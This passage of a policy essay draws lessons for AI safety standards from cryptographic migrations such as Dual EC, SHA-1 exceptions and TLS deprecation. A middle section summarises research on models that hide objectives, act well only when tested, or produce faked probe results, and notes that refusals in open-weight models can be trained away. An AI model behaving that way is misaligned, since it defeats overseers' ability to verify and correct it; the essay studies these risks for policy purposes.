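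Whoever chose the points *P* and *Q* could easily have kept a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. Anyone who knows *d* can recover *sQ* from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the 16 bits the generator omits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives the generator's next secret, since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and with that secret he can predict all later output.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) chose the points *P* and *Q*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reconstructs how the algorithm became part of the standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two authors at NIST, asked where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that there was another way to generate *Q*, which would have made a hidden *d* much less likely. He wrote that the NSA had rejected the idea and that he was not allowed to discuss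 it publicly. In an internal draft, Kelsey noted that the mathematics was at "the limit of my competence" and asked whether someone, perhaps from the NSA, could look it over.

In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door. NIST kept Dual EC in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. Cryptographers assumed that nobody would use a suspect generator that was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that appeared to confirm the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST's own list turned out to show Dual EC in dozens of commercial products. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of them.

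No public document proves that the NSA kept *d*. But a back door of this kind can also help someone other than its builder. In 2015 Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software, which used Dual EC. They had made customers' encrypted connections readable by replacing only a few constants.

Laboratories had confirmed by testing that the products on NIST's list computed Dual EC correctly. Such tests could not have revealed the back door, because the generator's output is the same whether or not somebody knows *d*. Shumow and Ferguson found the back door by studying the design.

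In April 2014 NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it finished removing the algorithm the following year. Its outside advisers told it to hire more cryptographers and said it must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted" (NIST, 2014). NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* describes the written procedures it issued in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. NIST added "global acceptability" to the principles in those procedures because commenters asked for it. The post-quantum competition opened in December 2016.

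NIST kept consulting the NSA, as federal law requires, but tried to become competent enough to disagree with it. Bodies that write AI safety standards are in Kelsey's position, because much of the knowledge about how the most capable models work is inside the companies that sell them.

### One exchange for TLS, many for IPsec

Products that use the same trusted algorithm can still be incompatible. The post-quantum migration allows a close comparison between TLS and IPsec, the protocol companies use to encrypt traffic between their offices and data centres.

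TLS engineers settled on a single hybrid exchange, X25519MLKEM768. It runs a current elliptic-curve exchange alongside ML-KEM and derives the key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. Cloudflare turned on a hybrid exchange in 2022, two years before NIST finished the ML-KEM standard (Cloudflare, 2026). By April 2026, hybrid ML-KEM protected more than two-thirds of human (non-bot) TLS traffic to Cloudflare's network.

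Standardization took longer for IPsec. A 2020 IETF specification relied on keys that the two sides had shared in advance or obtained through quantum key distribution, which needs special hardware and a dedicated link. Another, in 2023, let two devices run up to seven extra key exchanges but did not name the algorithms, so vendors chose their own. According to InfoQ (2026), Palo Alto Networks shipped more than seven sets of algorithms, most of which do not work with other vendors' products. A full specification for hybrid ML-KEM in IPsec arrived only in late 2025, roughly four years behind TLS. In April 2026, Cloudflare could make post-quantum connections to Cisco and Fortinet devices that followed this specification, but not to Palo Alto devices.

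Cloudflare blames part of the delay on the IPsec community's interest in quantum key distribution. Its comparison with TLS leaves out an advantage that TLS had from the start. A few browser makers and large hosts control both ends of much of the web's traffic and can update them centrally, while an IPsec connection often joins devices from different manufacturers. But the incompatibility was avoidable, because it arose from a choice that vendors needed to make the same way and that the 2023 specification left open.

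A law that required AI developers to watermark the images their models generate, without specifying a format, could lead to the same result. Each developer could comply by using its own watermark, so a newspaper checking a photograph would need every developer's detector.

### Supporting the new version is not enough

TLS replaced SSL 3.0 in 1999. Fifteen years later, many browsers and servers still had SSL 3.0 enabled to work with old equipment. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed that this endangered even people whose browser and bank both supported TLS.

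Normally a check during the handshake detects tampering with the choice of version. But some faulty servers failed when a browser offered them a new version, so browsers retried failed connections with an older one. An attacker on the network could block the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, then exploit the way SSL 3.0 pads its messages to recover a login cookie, using about 256 requests for each byte. The IETF banned SSL 3.0 in June 2015 with *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (Barnes, Thomson and colleagues, 2015).

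The US government may be leaving room for the same mistake. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "transition" their most sensitive systems to post-quantum encryption by the end of 2030. Goldberg and Voci (2026) of Cloudflare, in *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone*, complain that the order never defines "transition". An agency could say it had finished when its systems supported the new algorithms, preferred them, or refused the old ones. Goldberg and Voci want the definition to include switching off the quantum-vulnerable options, which would prevent downgrade attacks.

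Two details complicate their definition. A hybrid exchange still contains an elliptic-curve algorithm, so a system has to refuse connections without ML-KEM, not all connections that use elliptic curves. In current versions of TLS, the server's signature on the opening messages would normally expose a forced downgrade, but a quantum computer could forge that signature too. The protection therefore ends once such a machine exists, unless signatures have migrated by then.

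For an AI developer, the equivalent of SSL 3.0 is an old model that customers can still use. Suppose a company adds a safeguard to its newest model but keeps offering last year's model without it. Someone who wants to avoid the safeguard can select the older model without an attack. If the rule required only that the company deploy the safeguard, the company would count as finished. The rule has to cover every model the company still serves and every way customers can reach those models.

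### Waiting for a certificate

A product that runs the right algorithm and rejects the old one may still not satisfy a federal buyer. Agencies also need its cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that does the encrypting, to be validated by a joint US and Canadian programme. An accredited laboratory tests each module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report.

The programme's own move from the FIPS 140-2 standard to its successor, FIPS 140-3, produced a long queue. The programme stopped taking most new submissions under the old standard in April 2022. By February 2024 only 19 modules had passed under the new one, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* (2024), and the programme agreed to grant provisional validations to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. These validations last two years instead of five. SafeLogic, which sells validated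 modules, reported in 2025 that the programme's part of the work had risen from an average of 367 days to 542.

The old validations stopped counting for new systems on 21 September 2026. Two months earlier, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, had counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratories. NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules on 30 November. The review queue had probably shrunk, though the two counts may not cover the same stages.

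FedRAMP told cloud companies whose new cryptographic module was still waiting for validation that they could stay on the old module or move early to the new one. Either way, they had to record the choice as an open vulnerability, so a company that upgraded before its certificate arrived was treated the same as one that didn't upgrade.

If validating an AI model took 542 days, the developer would have moved on to a successor before the certificate was issued. An AI safety scheme would therefore need to offer provisional approval from the beginning or certify something that changes less often than the model.

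### What AI companies can standardise on

AI safety has nothing like the ML-KEM standard, from which any competent engineer can build the same mechanism and test it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) counts seventeen laws, codes and frameworks that governments and international bodies have adopted or strengthened since 2019. Most set out what companies should assess, document and report. The table lists the main texts a coordinator could build on.

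| Text | Who writes it | How far it has got | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Version 1.0 in January 2023, with a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 | Voluntary steps for identifying, measuring and managing risks, with no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | Published in December 2023; companies can obtain certificates | How an organisation manages its AI work |
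| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | Final in July 2025; voluntary | Transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security |
| Harmonised standards for the EU AI Act | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | Missed a deadline of April 2025; a first draft went out for public comment that October | Technical requirements for high-risk uses of AI |
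| AI Verify | A foundation set up by Singapore's government | In use | Software tests and a questionnaire |

The harmonised standards would carry the most legal weight, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. They are also the furthest behind, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems partly because the standards were not ready. The code of practice fills a similar gap for general-purpose models, and a developer can sign it to show how it meets its duties under the Act.

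An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by comparison, is evidence about a company's management. Two certified companies can sell models with entirely different safeguards, whereas two products that pass the same AES test implement the same algorithm.

### Which mechanisms allow a pass or fail test

Engineers can write a specification and a test for a checkable feature such as a watermark. The specification defines the signal. The tester generates a thousand images, crops and compresses them, and counts how many still have a watermark the detector can find. Somebody has to set the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate, much as NIST fixed the approved versions of ML-KEM. The detector is harder to standardise because publishing it helps people learn how to remove the watermark.

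Organisational processes are easy to specify, but tests reveal little about how well developers carry them out. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Anyone can check whether a report exists, and a regulator can check whether an incident was reported on time, but neither check shows whether the risk assessment was any good. An earlier Californian bill, SB-1047, would have added outside safety checks, but the governor vetoed it.

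Seth and Sankarapu accept that tests can measure some aspects of a model's behavior, such as bias, resistance to specified kinds of bad input, or whether it has a certain ability. They regard AI Verify as the best existing example because its claims are mostly limited to these. A developer could also state a safety claim in terms of effort, for instance that ten specialists with full access tried for a week and failed to get weapons instructions out of the model. Such a claim can clearly pass or fail, though it covers only those ten people and that week.

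Governments want to know more than this. Seth and Sankarapu argue that recent rules depend on evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, does not deceive its overseers and will not escape control, and that behavioural testing cannot supply that evidence, however extensive it is. A model with no hidden aim could pass every test, but so could one that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well until it is released. Their test records would be identical, so an evaluator could not use them to tell which model he has, and Dual EC's testers faced the same difficulty.

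To see how widespread the problem is, Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 texts, including SB-1047 and some voluntary company policies. They compared the model access needed to check each text's claims with the access that outside evaluators normally get. Every main case included at least one claim that evaluators could not check. The comparison involves considerable judgement, and they checked only four of the texts against the primary legal wording. SB-53 itself asks for reports, and Seth and Sankarapu interpret the law as assuming that these reports must establish the absence of hidden objectives. But the logical argument about the two models is sound and does not depend on the survey.

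They propose looking inside the model, as Shumow and Ferguson did with Dual EC. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They cite work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which teams with tools for inspecting a model did much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to its data. That exercise is better evidence that access helps than that any particular tool does.

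Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer would make a testable claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would support the claim with a probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model responsible for refusing, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work on sealed hardware against thresholds fixed in advance and publish the result, pass or fail. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not feasible on the largest models.

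Seth and Sankarapu anticipate several objections. One is that aviation and medical regulators already manage with tests and a structured written argument for safety. They answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody has a comparable account of a frontier model. Another is that evaluators already get voluntary access before release, but Seth and Sankarapu respond that this access mostly lets evaluators query the model from outside.

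The objection they take most seriously is that internal evidence could mislead in the same way. A developer under pressure to pass could train a model that produces the expected probe results while something else drives its behaviour. They hope three independent kinds of evidence would be harder to fake than one, but they have not shown this. Existing techniques also have a mixed record, and some of the more ambitious ones have done worse than simple probes.

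Other researchers would avoid the question by building deployments that stay safe even if the model has bad intentions, for example by having a separate system monitor its actions and block dangerous ones. Seth and Sankarapu object that laws often require answers about the model itself, which a monitor cannot provide. But this approach has a practical advantage for coordinating a rollout, because engineers can specify a monitor and testers can attack it. Governments could write their rules about the monitor instead. If their pilot cannot make internal evidence reproducible, Seth and Sankarapu would move partly in this direction by having governments narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

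## Finding the systems that must change and handling those that cannot

An organisation that has chosen a new algorithm still has to find every place where it uses the old one. Cryptography is inside web servers, door locks, backup systems and programs that a contractor wrote years ago, and usually no employee knows about all of it. Worldpay, a large payment processor, overlooked part of its network while moving to SHA-2, and failed to renew some SHA-1 certificates before CAs had to stop issuing them at the end of 2015. If it had noticed in December, it could have renewed them for another year without asking anyone for permission.

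### What an inventory lists

Engineers record this information in a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a product. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* describes the most common format, which has entries for algorithms, protocols, certificates, and keys and other secrets. Each entry includes the details needed to judge its risk. For example, an entry gives the exact variant of AES, because "AES" alone is too vague. A certificate's entry includes its expiry date, because an RSA certificate that lasts another 20 years is a bigger problem than one that expires next week. The format also distinguishes code that implements an algorithm from programs that use it, since a software library may contain SHA-1 that nothing calls.

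*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) tells US federal agencies to build these lists with automated tools wherever possible. Some tools read source code, and others probe the network to find which algorithms each server offers. However, a network scan misses files encrypted on a disk, and a source-code scan cannot cover a device whose maker keeps the code secret.

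After finding the code, programmers still have to change it. In Rameshan and Messmer's example of a program that signs its audit log, one line hard-codes six choices, including the algorithm, the hash function and the signature encoding. To change the algorithm, a programmer has to rewrite every such line. Rameshan and Messmer also examined six widely used cryptographic tools and services, and none could convert an existing key to a new algorithm.

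### Whether to finish the list before acting

Microsoft's *Building your cryptographic inventory* calls a comprehensive inventory the "first and most critical step" and reports that 15 countries and the EU recommend or require that some organisations make one. Under President Trump's June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026), each US agency's migration lead oversees its cryptographic inventory. Vought gave agencies 120 days to submit a plan and set aside 2026 and 2027 for inventories and strategy. Pilots follow in 2027 and 2028, and the last systems move by 2035.

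Goldberg and Voci warn against waiting for a complete list before starting. They argue that an agency could spend a whole procurement cycle compiling one, and that it might be out of date when finished. A CBOM also leaves out systems that ought to use encryption but don't, and it lists keys without showing what they protect. They would rather start with a "quantum impact inventory", which covers the damage a break-in to each system would do, how likely it is and which fixes are feasible. Meanwhile, an organisation can send its traffic through a connection that already has post-quantum encryption, which protects the systems behind it before anyone has upgraded them. *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC* recommends a similar shortcut but warns that taking it means accepting some risk.

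Each company's advice suits what it sells. Microsoft's post lists its own scanning products, and Cloudflare, where Goldberg and Voci work, sells the protected connections. The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, since Vought tells agencies to prioritize their most sensitive systems, and Microsoft ranks systems by risk after finding them.

An organisation can add a new algorithm at the few points where its traffic meets the internet before it has a full inventory of the systems behind them. It has to finish the inventory before it switches off the old algorithm, because any device missing from the inventory stops working that day, as Worldpay's terminals nearly did.

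In December 2026 the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency's "immediate" steps start with an inventory and would take months to years, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). They include sorting through equipment that nobody can patch, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, so the cheapest way to deal with such equipment is to avoid buying it.

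An AI developer can easily list the models it serves. Deployers have a harder job, because models come inside software they buy and employees use chatbots on their own accounts. CycloneDX has had a format for listing machine-learning models since 2023. A list of models would not reveal that somebody forgot to install a filter, which is the same gap that Goldberg and Voci see in a CBOM.

### Phones that could not read the new certificates

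Some devices in an inventory cannot change. Windows XP before its third service pack could not check a SHA-2 signature, and neither could many old Android phones. In late 2015 Cloudflare tested the browsers that connected to its network, which had more than 2.2 billion visitors a month, and found that at least 98.31% supported SHA-2. The remaining 1.69%, more than 37 million people, would see an error page on any site that had only a SHA-2 certificate. The share of users without support was 0.74% in the United States, 5.25% in Yemen and 6.08% in China. Facebook put the worldwide share higher, at 3% to 7% of browsers.

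When Mozilla moved its own site to SHA-2, Firefox downloads fell because people with old browsers could no longer reach the page that offered a new one.

Cloudflare kept two certificates for each site, one signed with SHA-2 and one with SHA-1. Its servers used each browser's opening message to work out what it supported, then sent the SHA-2 certificate to browsers that could read it and the SHA-1 certificate to the rest. Facebook and Alibaba did the same. But the ban on new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016 would eventually end the supply, so Cloudflare and Facebook asked the CA/Browser Forum to create a "Legacy Verified" certificate. CAs could sign it with SHA-1 for organisations that proved they sent it only to old browsers. Twitter supported the idea, but the Forum did not adopt it.

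The proposal came about a year too early. In 2016 the main browsers still accepted SHA-1, so an attacker could have used a forged certificate against anybody, however carefully Cloudflare chose which certificate to send. Vetting the applicants would have reduced the chance of a forgery, but every new SHA-1 signature added some risk for everyone. After the browsers dropped SHA-1 in 2017, only people with old devices would have faced that risk, and for them a weak certificate was arguably better than no encryption.

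### Payment terminals and the price of an exception

Worldpay asked for an exception in February 2016, through its CA, Symantec. *Proposed limited exception to SHA-1 issuance* (Markham, 2016) put the request to Mozilla's public mailing list. More than 10,000 of Worldpay's card terminals worldwide could not process SHA-2 and would stop working unless it got nine SHA-1 certificates within days. Some CAs had withdrawn old root certificates from browsers so they could keep signing SHA-1 certificates for such equipment, but Worldpay's terminals did not trust any of those roots.

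Markham, of Mozilla, proposed strict conditions. Each certificate could last at most 90 days. Symantec had to record it in a public log, announce it to the Forum and have its auditor confirm that there were no others. It also had to mark the certificates as revoked for Firefox, so that they would work in terminals but not on the web. The permission covered only Worldpay.

Andrew Ayer, a security engineer, objected that an exception would teach companies not to take deadlines seriously. He also noted that revoking a certificate has no effect on a secret second certificate with the same hash. Eric Mill thought Worldpay should buy its customers new terminals, because a precedent would do the web more harm. Others replied that companies had bought large numbers of SHA-1 certificates in the last weeks of 2015 without any conditions, so nine more hardly mattered.

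Ayer was right that most of the conditions did not prevent a collision. Richard Barnes of Mozilla gave a better reason for accepting the risk: the known attacks need an applicant who deliberately crafts the request, and Worldpay was an identified company with no motive to do so. Random serial numbers would make even a crafted request fail. The other conditions mainly made the exception public and inconvenient, which discouraged companies from asking for one. Mozilla allowed the certificates but complained that the request had come less than two weeks before Worldpay needed an answer.

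More companies did ask, as Ayer had predicted. In March, CAs sought a general arrangement for payment companies. Mozilla refused, according to *SHA1 options for payment processors* (2016), and told each company to apply on its own merits. Sleevi (2016), in *SHA1 options for payment processors*, added that Google would allow no exception without public discussion and that a CA that issued certificates anyway risked punishment. Under the procedure that followed, applicants published the exact contents of each certificate before the CA signed it, so outsiders could look for signs of a prepared collision.

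In its *SHA-1 Exception Request to CA/Browser Forum c/o Symantec* (2016), TSYS blamed the growing use of payment software built into shops' other systems, which involved nearly 220 software vendors and resellers. First Data, another processor, had the largest problem. According to Lamb's *SHA-1 exception First Data* (2016), the company gave its customers a deadline at the end of June, then set a new one when many missed it. A quarter of them, 300,000, missed the new deadline too.

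| Company | Date of request | Affected | Latest expiry allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldpay | February 2016 | More than 10,000 terminals | 90 days after issue |
| TSYS | June 2016 | Nearly 220 software vendors and resellers | 10 February 2017 |
| First Data | September 2016 | 300,000 terminals | 31 December 2016 |

Writing for Symantec in *SHA-1 exception request*, Coclin (2016) passed on First Data's reply that it had updated everything under its own control, but that other firms made, sold and maintained most of the terminals. In the same thread, Markham (2016) concluded that either First Data had not treated SHA-1 as urgent, or replacing terminals would take up to eighteen months even after the discovery of a serious flaw.

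First Data wanted certificates that lasted until 15 March 2017. In *SHA-1 exception request* (2016), Mozilla would allow them only until the end of 2016, citing fairness to companies that had met the deadline. This was somewhat inconsistent, because TSYS had been given until February. Still, none of the three got an open-ended exception, and each had to explain publicly why it was late.

### Triple DES, the stopgap that stayed

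Triple DES lasted much longer, partly because it was convenient. It encrypts data with one DES key, decrypts the result with another and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, so a bank could install new machines that still worked with its old ones.

Sources disagree about how long the move to AES took, probably because they measure different things. Campbell (2025), in *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says it took about five years, from 2001 to 2006, while Ott and Peikert list it among the migrations that took a decade or more. Campbell mainly describes servers and high-security applications, which changed early. Payment cards and cash machines kept using Triple DES long afterwards.

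The delay left data at risk because Triple DES encrypts in blocks of only 64 bits. Repeated blocks become likely after about 32 gigabytes under one key, and they leak information. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this weakness to recover a login cookie from 785 gigabytes of captured traffic. NIST responded by limiting each set of keys to about 8 megabytes of data, then disallowed new encryption with Triple DES after 2023. Agencies may still use it to decrypt old files. Restricting the algorithm in stages gave owners time to replace it and reduced what an attacker could gain in the meantime.

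### Equipment that broke TLS 1.3

Old equipment can block a migration even when both ends of a connection are ready. Many companies and schools inspect their internet traffic with devices that read the opening messages of each TLS connection. When browser makers tested drafts of TLS 1.3, some of these devices dropped connections they did not recognise. In February 2017, after Google switched on a draft version in Chrome, Blue Coat devices cut off users, including many in a Maryland school district with about 50,000 Chromebooks. Google had to switch it off. Campbell blames such devices for slowing the rollout of TLS 1.3, although the new version was faster and more secure.

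The designers got around these devices by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. A browser's opening message lists version 1.2 in the old version field and mentions 1.3 only in an optional field that older devices ignore. The browser also sends a made-up session number, which the server repeats, so they appear to be resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. Both sides can send a leftover message from older versions that does nothing in TLS 1.3. Everything after that is encrypted, leaving nothing else that would cause the device to block the connection. The designers added most of this in November 2017, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018.

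The protocol now permanently carries these useless parts. To avoid a repeat, Google's engineers made Chrome include random, meaningless values in its lists of supported options. A device that rejects unfamiliar values therefore fails while its maker is still testing it, rather than years later when a real new option arrives. The problem may still return with post-quantum cryptography. Campbell estimates that a TLS exchange using both old and new algorithms may exceed 15 kilobytes, compared with about 4 today, and some devices could discard it.

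The software that AI deployers build around a model poses a similar problem. A program that expects an invoice total may crash when a new safeguard makes the model return a refusal. Model developers can borrow both techniques by delivering refusals in a format that existing programs already handle and by giving customers test requests that always trigger a refusal.

### Making the change free and automatic

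Most websites that lacked encryption had no obsolete equipment to replace, but their owners had to pay for a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it, and many did not think it worth the trouble. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority that opened to the public in December 2015, removed most of that work. The owner installs a program that requests a certificate. To confirm that the requester controls the site, Let's Encrypt tells the program to put a particular file on it, then issues the certificate after checking that the file is there. The program repeats this process before the 90-day certificate expires.

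| Date | Certificates issued by Let's Encrypt | Share of pages Firefox loaded over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Public launch | Under 40% |
| June 2017 | 100 million | 58% |
| February 2020 | 1 billion | 81% |

By 2020 Let's Encrypt served 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and a budget of $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site. Browser warnings were also pushing owners to adopt HTTPS, so Let's Encrypt was not responsible for the whole increase. But a warning only gives owners a reason to change, and a small site with no technical staff also needs the change to be easy.

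Automatic renewal also makes the next migration easier. If a CA changes the algorithm it signs with, its customers' sites receive the new one within 90 days, without most owners noticing. The bank that needed a year to replace 35,000 certificates by hand did not have this option. Cloudflare has taken the same approach with post-quantum encryption, which Goldberg and Voci say it gives to every customer at no extra cost.

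However, automation on the server cannot update visitors' devices. In November 2020 Let's Encrypt warned that about a third of Android devices would reject its certificates the following year, when an older CA's root certificate expired. Those versions of Android did not check the expiry dates of root certificates, so the older CA was able to vouch for Let's Encrypt again, and the phones kept accepting Let's Encrypt certificates for another three years.

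Small deployers of AI are like small website owners. A dental practice whose website builder includes a chatbot will have whatever safeguards the AI developer or the website builder turns on by default, because the practice will not read safety standards or compare filters.

### Old models that customers still use

Businesses often build products on one fixed version of a model, because a newer one may respond differently to instructions they have spent months adjusting. Individual users also get attached to models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days after they complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

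Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and retired it in July 2025, and Claude 3 Opus lasted from March 2024 to January 2026, which suggests a usual lifespan of about two years. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. A developer that retires a model generally also ends access to the versions that customers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data.

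Open-weight models have no end date. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face in 2025. It is too limited to be dangerous, and automated systems account for many of the downloads, but it shows how long a useful model can stay in circulation. Developers also build new models from open-weight ones. Alibaba said in 2025 that they had made more than 100,000 from its Qwen family. None of these would receive a safeguard that Alibaba later added to Qwen.

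A model embedded in a product may fall on either side of this line. In November 2025 a consumer group found that a talking teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, discussed sex and told children where to find knives. OpenAI was able to cut off the toy's maker because the bear sent its conversations to OpenAI's servers. If the maker had put an open-weight model inside the bear, cutting it off would not have stopped the toys already in children's bedrooms from talking.

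Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests does not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, often with a small number of examples. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute instead removed texts about biological threats from the data before training a model. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, far more than earlier methods withstood. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation.

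### What a safeguard costs

The computing power a safeguard uses and the ordinary requests it blocks affect how many companies will adopt it and how long they will put it off. Anthropic published unusually specific figures for its classifiers, separate models that read its main model's requests and answers and block those about making weapons. In its tests in early 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, but they used 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported an improved version that added only about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. This version runs a light check on every exchange and a thorough one only on suspicious exchanges.

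Anthropic measured its own product on one narrow subject, so the figures are a poor guide to the cost of safeguards in areas such as medical advice, where harmless and harmful requests look alike. They do show that the cost can fall quickly. A mandate written in early 2025 might have exempted companies that could not afford a quarter more computing power, and within a year most of those companies would not have needed the exemption.

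Delaying a release also has drawbacks. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The company released the model on 5 August, after training a copy to be as dangerous as possible and concluding that the copy did not reach its threshold for high risk. The delay was less than a month, which is short compared with how long the model will remain in use.

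### Which tactics carry over

Exceptions like Worldpay's would work for a model that its developer hosts. A hospital that needs time to test a successor could keep last year's model for 90 days, with the hospital's name published and its usage monitored, and the developer would then switch the model off. The developer should refuse open-ended and sector-wide exceptions, as Mozilla did. It also has to know who the customer is, because the argument for Worldpay relied on the company having no motive to forge a certificate, and a developer cannot assume that an anonymous customer has no motive to misuse a model.

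A protective layer works even better, because one filter in front of the servers can cover every old model, including those customers have fine-tuned. This resembles the protected connections that Goldberg and Voci recommend for systems nobody has upgraded. Classifiers are therefore more practical to mandate than anything that requires retraining each model, although the filter has to handle whatever the old models can still do.

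Cloudflare's use of two certificates is a worse guide for AI developers. Its servers gave the weaker certificate only to devices that could not use the better one, and the owner of an old phone had no reason to prefer the weaker one. Someone who wants an unprotected model would have reason to claim to need it, so a developer cannot choose safeguards based on what the customer's software reports it supports.

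None of these tactics reaches an open-weight copy on somebody's own computer. An honest company can put a filter in front of its copy, but a person who wants to misuse the model will leave the filter out. SHA-1 certificates disappeared because they expired and CAs stopped renewing them, whereas model weights don't expire. Most users may move to better models, but the old one stays as capable as it was at release. For open-weight models, a mandatory safeguard therefore has to be in place before release, and the rule has to cover whether to publish the weights at all.

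## Setting deadlines that firms believe

Mozilla could refuse to give First Data extra months in 2016 because everyone knew that browsers were about to stop accepting SHA-1. Most migration dates have been less certain. Whether a deadline holds depends partly on whether firms expect it to. A firm that expects a deadline to move saves money by waiting, and if many firms wait, enforcing the date would break so many systems that whoever set it has to move it.

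The table covers seven past dates. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the security rules for firms that handle card payments.

| What had to end | First date, and who set it | What would happen on the day | When it took effect | Still unconverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | May 2007, NIST | Products lose federal validation for DES | On time | Not reported |
| 1024-bit RSA for signing | End of 2010, NIST | Products lose validation for short keys | End of 2013 | Not reported |
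| Two-key Triple DES for encryption | End of 2010, NIST | Products lose validation for it | End of 2015 | Not reported |
| Three-key Triple DES for encryption | End of 2023, NIST | Products lose validation for it | On time | Not reported |
| SSL and TLS 1.0 in card payments | 30 June 2016, PCI SSC | Merchants fail security scans | 30 June 2018 | Not reported |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Firefox, Chrome and Edge | March 2020, four browser makers | Browsers show an error page | June and July 2020 | More than 850,000 sites in March 2020 |
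| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Internet Explorer | First half of 2020, Microsoft | The browser refuses to connect by default | 20 September 2022 | Not reported |

Only the browser makers' deadline comes with a count of how many websites accept each version of TLS, because anyone can connect to a public website and check.

### NIST's dates

DES was the easiest case. In 1998 a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found a DES key in under three days. NIST withdrew the cipher in May 2005, gave agencies two years to stop using it, and kept to that date. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) calls the move from DES to AES a notable exception to the usual slow pace, and attributes this to the danger of attacks like the one in 1998. Triple DES also helped, because an agency could give up DES without moving to AES.

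The next change was harder. Breaking an algorithm with *k* bits of security takes about 2^*k* steps, and in 2005 NIST announced that the federal minimum would rise from 80 bits to 112 at the end of 2010. That would rule out 1024-bit RSA and two-key Triple DES, which reuses its first key for the third step. In 2009, NIST's *The Transitioning of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes* admitted that the change was "not so easily done". For instance, discussions about the government's identity cards had shown that a signature on a document, which someone may check years later, needs different treatment from one that a computer checks immediately to let somebody in.

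Barker and Roginsky (2011), in *Transitions*, allowed 1024-bit RSA signatures for three more years, explaining that factoring had progressed more slowly than NIST expected in 2005. Researchers had not factored a 768-bit number until December 2009, after six months of computing, and they thought a 1024-bit number would be a thousand times harder. *Transitions* also noted that some widely used protocols still required 1024-bit keys.

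Slow progress in factoring was a good reason to wait, because the 2010 date had been a forecast of when the keys would become unsafe. The delay probably did little harm, as the public factoring record had reached only 829 bits by 2020. The protocols' lack of readiness was a weaker reason, since their makers had had five years to change them. Barker and Roginsky did not say how much weight they gave each reason, so a vendor could conclude that being unprepared was enough to move a NIST date.

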